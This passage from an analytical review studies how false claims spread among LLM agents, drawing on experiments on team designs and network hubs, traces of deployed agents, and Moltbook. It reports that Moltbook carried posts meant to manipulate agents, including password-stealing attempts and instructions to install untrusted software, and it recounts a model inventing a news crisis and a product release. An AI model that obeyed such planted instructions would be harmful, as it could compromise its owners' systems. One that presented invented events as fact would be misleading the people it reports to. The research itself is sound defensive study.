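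Detecting false claims was of little use unless the system also stopped them. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the ability to block or return a message, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean, barely more than the 2.2% with no defence. Those low figures must largely reflect deliberate attacks, because plain insertion rarely worked. The verifier in the debates had a similar weakness because it listed doubtful claims but left them in the discussion.

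Blocking can also stop useful work. A competing guardrail that checked whole messages kept 79% of final products clean, but only 11% of its runs produced a result that was both clean and usable. If researchers count only contaminated outputs, a defence that blocks most of the work will look safe.

### What the seventeen-fold figure measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), reports the widely quoted result that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while a central coordinator limits the amplification to 4.4-fold. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, covering nine models and six benchmarks in areas such as financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget.

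The quoted figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each run's log. They don't compare how often teams and single agents failed. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The table lists the token-based figures alongside average success rates. Its last column is the failure-rate ratio calculated from those averages, which for three of the designs is slightly below their range.

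| Team design | Who exchanges messages | Token-based amplification | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | nobody | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | all agents with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | coordinator with each worker | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | coordinator with workers, and some workers with one another | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

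Failures could not have increased 17-fold, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks. Even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

The 17.2 figure also cannot describe contagion, because the independent agents never sent one another messages. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so any agent's mistake went straight into the result. The figure is evidence of what happens when nobody checks the work. The agents in Becker and colleagues' silent vote were just as isolated, but a majority could outvote a mistake.

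Kim and colleagues tested whether their amplification measure helped predict performance. The measure had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its combination with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), but not after correction for the 19 coefficients they tested. They gave each team design one fixed amplification value for all tasks and models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of amplification from that of anything else that differs between the designs.

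The logs give some support to the idea that a coordinator catches errors. Agents in independent teams left out necessary context in 24.1% of cases and contradicted themselves in 16.8%, compared with 8.3% and 9.1% in centralised teams. Yet the centralised teams solved no more tasks overall than a single agent. Results varied widely by task. A coordinator raised performance by 80.8% on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question in parallel, but halved it on a Minecraft planning task whose steps had to be done in order.

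### Density and hubs

Experiments that vary the network find that the same links spread both errors and corrections. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, connected six GPT-3.5 agents in patterns ranging from a chain to a complete network. A wrong answer forced on one agent did the most damage in the complete network, and its effect was up to 19% smaller in the chain. But a correct answer given to one agent also had 10.5% more influence in the complete network. The group was most accurate when the density of connections was intermediate.

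Well-connected agents also spread whatever information they have. In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) gave 100 agents different documents and let them discuss questions about the documents. More agents reached the right answer when the most influential ones had the correct documents, but giving those documents to less influential agents made little difference. Putting a stronger model in the well-connected positions also helped.

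The best-informed agent in a network may not become its hub. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents decide how strongly to connect to one another, then followed true and false claims through the resulting networks. Both kinds of claim spread further when they started with central agents, and false claims that started at the edge often stayed there. Agents running on stronger models generally became more central, but the jobs they were given could reverse this. Agents told to explain gained more influence than agents told to verify, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model.

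A defence can reduce the risk from hubs without removing them. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* tested one that gives less weight to unreliable agents, checks their claims against outside sources and isolates the least reliable ones. In hub-heavy networks, it lowered the estimated number of new adopters per adopter from 1.21 to 0.92, below the threshold for growth. Across all networks, the share of claims that were false and unsupported fell from 11.8% to 7.2%. But the main tests used only six agents, so they provide little evidence about large networks with a few dominant hubs.

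### Group errors without a planted seed

A group can also develop a bias that its members don't have individually. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which pairs of agents choose between two words and score points for matching. The researchers didn't introduce a preference, but repeated play could strengthen or reverse an individual bias, or create a new one. With the words "straight" and "gay", for example, individual Llama agents favoured "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

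Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test on a small group may not predict what a larger one will do. Flint and colleagues call these biases "misalignment", meaning a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. Neither word was false, so the result concerns shared conventions and not errors of fact. But it shows that agreement among many agents can come from the way they interact, without any new evidence.

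An error may also survive because each agent leaves it to the others to deal with, a problem called diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies this problem in cooperative teams whose members were each trained to behave as intended. The paper draws partly on psychologists' studies of bystanders and concludes that giving one agent authority over the outcome can help prevent the problem.

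## What records of deployed agents show

In the experiments, researchers chose the false claim and which agents would see it, but records of deployed agents cover errors that nobody planted. Two large sets of these records are traces of agents carrying out tasks and the archives of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### Losses at each handoff

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) measured how much an agent carries forward from what it reads, using 600 traces from a research agent that answered questions by searching the web. A search result counted as carried forward if the agent's next turn contained its address or the distinctive words of its title. In the 550 cases where a search returned a single result, the agent carried it forward 57% of the time. When a search returned ten results, the agent carried forward about 35% of them. The chance that the agent would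 ever use a new source was also about a fifth lower when it had already found twice as many sources.

Some of this loss is probably sound filtering, since nothing from an irrelevant page should carry over into the next turn. The losses occurred within a single agent, and the paper applies the 57% figure to teams by assuming that a coordinator keeps the same share of what its workers report. The research traces contain no coordinator, so they can't be used to test that assumption.

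A second dataset does cover messages between agents. It contains 1,012 traces of benchmark runs from five multi-agent frameworks, labeled for coordination failures. Each label applies to a whole run, so Rong He estimated the rate for individual briefs (the instructions one agent gives another) by assuming that each brief fails independently. By that estimate, 93.9% of briefs stay on target. This is the closest there is to a measurement of the corrupted delegation that Hammond and colleagues warned about.

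A loss of one in sixteen at each handoff compounds quickly. In Magentic, one of the five frameworks, the median run had 17 handoffs, so the chance that all 17 briefs are on target is 0.939¹⁷, or about 34%. The confidence interval for the on-target rate, 93.5% to 96.0%, gives a range of 32% to 50%. The definition of failure makes an even larger difference. If only derailed tasks and ignored input count as failures, the on-target rate rises to 97.7% and the chance of a clean run to 67%.

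The 34% is not independent evidence that long runs go wrong, because most of the evidence for the rate per brief came from Magentic, where 60% of runs were labeled with the failure. The calculation therefore largely reverses the steps used to estimate that rate. Runs that go wrong also tend to loop and log more handoffs, which makes each brief look riskier than it is. A worker that misunderstands its brief may still return something useful.

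Long chains of handoffs may also be rare in everyday use. Only 7.8% of 7,244 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex started a subagent. About three quarters of the rounds that started any subagents started just one, and no subagent started another.

### An error message that became a news story

When information is lost, a model may fill the gap with a false belief. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes how this happened in a personal assistant that Wu has run since March 2026. A nightly job passes about 290 notes through a language model in batches, and a further model call then looks for patterns in the results. One night a malformed character cut a request short, and the server rejected it. A logging bug then put the text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" where the findings for the next call should have been. The model produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging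 Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent it to Wu as a routine digest.

The server really had rejected the request, so a fact-check of this pipeline's first stage would have found no error. The most important fix was a one-line change that kept error messages out of the data passed to the next step. In another incident, the assistant added a list of relevant research papers to the material for an evening digest. The model inferred that Wu's own project must have shipped, so it announced a release that had not happened.

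Wu documented 22 silent failures in eight weeks, four of them fabrications like these. People reading the output caught about 70% of the 22, while the system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none. Part of that gap comes from how the failures were selected, because the list left out failures that the tests caught. The accounts also all come from one owner describing one system. The errors passed between steps of a pipeline, not between separate agents as the Heifer claim did in the AI Village.

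### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in topic communities, but only agents are supposed to take part while humans watch. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. Far fewer were active. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found about 121,000 authors in 1.3 million posts collected up to 9 March.

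The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people install on their own computers. At regular intervals, an agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The interval was a few hours until Moltbook shortened it to 30 minutes on 5 February.

This checklist gives Moltbook's operators more reach than any hub among the agents, because an error in it would go directly to every agent. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48%. Advice to upvote good posts, which was not a checklist step, had little effect. It is uncertain how much of the drop the redesign caused, because every agent received the new checklist, leaving none for comparison. Posting had also more than doubled after another change a few days earlier, so part of the drop may have been that surge ending.

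### Attention without conversation

Attention on Moltbook is extremely concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when a few have almost everything. Over the first 12 days, it was 0.992 for upvotes received, compared with 0.601 for posts written. The experiments on hubs suggest that a false claim from one of the few widely read accounts would spread much further than one from an ordinary account.

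Agents rarely answer one another. Price and colleagues found that only about 1% of the links from commenters to post authors ran in both directions. Their data included at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so some return links are missing. Using a longer and fuller record, Zerhoudi and colleagues put the figure at 3.3%, compared with 22% to 60% in the studies of human platforms they cite. A claim can still spread one way from a popular post to thousands of readers, but low reciprocity removes one opportunity for correction. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the post's author never commented, so authors would seldom acknowledge a mistake there.

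Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a language classifier to label how each comment related to the message before it. About 65% had no argumentative connection to it, 34% supported it, and 0.01% disagreed with it. The last figure is suspiciously low. The classifier's developers trained it on human debates and social media, so it may miss disagreement written in the agents' style. Even so, the agents seem far more likely to ignore or endorse a claim than to challenge it.

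### Harmful posts and repeated phrases

Agents on Moltbook encounter a lot of content designed to influence them. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the platform's first 17 days and labelled 18.3% of them harmful. Most of the harmful posts were manipulative (12.9% of all posts), a category the researchers warn may be too broad. Another 1.5% of all posts were malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and instructions to install untrusted software. One spam campaign reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

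*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used a narrower category and covered a longer period. It classed 6.3% of 673,127 posts as propaganda and 1.0% as political propaganda. Only 1,402 agents posted any political propaganda, and ten of them wrote 24% of it. Both studies judged how posts were meant to influence readers, not whether their claims were false.

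The comments give a first indication of whether other agents joined in. Political propaganda made up 6.6% of the comments under political propaganda posts, compared with 2.1% under ordinary posts. Much of that gap reflects the political subject, because the share was 4.7% under political posts that were not propaganda. Of the comments under political propaganda posts, 69% were neither political nor propaganda.

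Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, tried to measure uptake directly. They looked for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used, treated the earliest post as the source, and counted every agent that used the phrase later as an adopter. This gave 10,323 cascades, averaging about 830 adoptions each. If exposures enter as plain counts, their fitted equation gives an agent a 0.8% chance of using a phrase with no exposure, 1.0% after one, 9% after ten and 22% after twenty, where the chance levels off.

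That looks like contagion that needs repetition, but in their second analysis, each additional exposure went with a 47% lower rate of adoption at any given moment. This may be because the agents most inclined to use a phrase adopt it early, leaving the less inclined to accumulate exposures. Neither result can therefore serve as an estimate of how persuasive a single message is.

Shared wording is also weak evidence that agents copied one another, let alone believed what they wrote. Agents often call their owners "my human", and the phrase appeared in 17.2% of early posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced it to Moltbook's instruction file, so agents could have used it without reading any posts. Automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens, which follow a fixed template, made up about 40% of the posts that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected. A researcher searching for repeated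 phrases would count both "my human" and the token messages as cascades.

### How much of it was human

Humans may have driven some of the activity. Li argues that they drove most of what made Moltbook famous, including agents' claims to be conscious and a joke religion called Crustafarianism. Li relies mainly on the timing of posts. An agent that follows its checklist should post at regular intervals, while a person will prompt it at irregular times. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between each account's posts by their mean. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li reads as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li reads as human-influenced.

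The test probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes at perfectly regular intervals and posts with probability *p* each time. Its score is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three times out of four. An agent that posts once in ten wake-ups scores 0.95 with no human involved. High scores are ambiguous. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who counted comments as well as posts, found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts still active at the end of their study, yet the typical gap between actions was under four minutes and often under one. People don't type at that rate around the clock, though they may have written scripts that post that often.

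Li also reports that no clearly autonomous account started any of six viral themes. But timing data could classify the originators of only four, and because 15.3% of accounts were classified as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. A 44-hour shutdown in early February was supposed to provide a separate check, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. However, the paper says in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that autonomous accounts did.

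Other evidence for human steering is stronger. As Li recounts, the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone and learned from it that about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's main comment sample, nearly all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which strongly suggests coordinated scripts.

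10a Labs replies that a malicious post is equally dangerous whoever writes it, because an agent that reads it may still follow its instructions. That is a good answer for someone protecting an agent from attack, but it doesn't help establish whether agents spread errors among themselves, because one person with a hundred accounts can make it look as if a hundred agents have adopted an error.

### No known source and no comparison group

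Records of deployed agents cover conditions that experiments seldom include, such as a mix of models, careless owners and real attackers. They can show that a kind of failure happens and how much manipulative material agents are likely to encounter. To measure how far an error spreads from agent to agent, researchers would also need to know where a claim started, whether it was false, and how many agents would have made it without getting it from another agent.

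Training a language model on Moltbook posts lowered its score on a test of truthfulness, but training on Reddit posts had a similar effect. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, studied how Moltbook might affect future models by training one on 232,000 Moltbook posts, and its score fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. The same amount of training on Reddit posts lowered the score to 21.4%, and with the lightest training, Reddit posts lowered it slightly more than Moltbook posts did. Without the Reddit comparison, the drop could be mistaken for an effect specific to agents' writing.

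The Moltbook archives have no such control for the spread of claims, and many of the most repeated claims, such as agents' statements about their own consciousness, have no agreed answer to check them against. Wu could trace a false report to one malformed character because one person held all the logs, but on Moltbook, records of what each agent read before posting are scattered across thousands of private computers, if they still exist.
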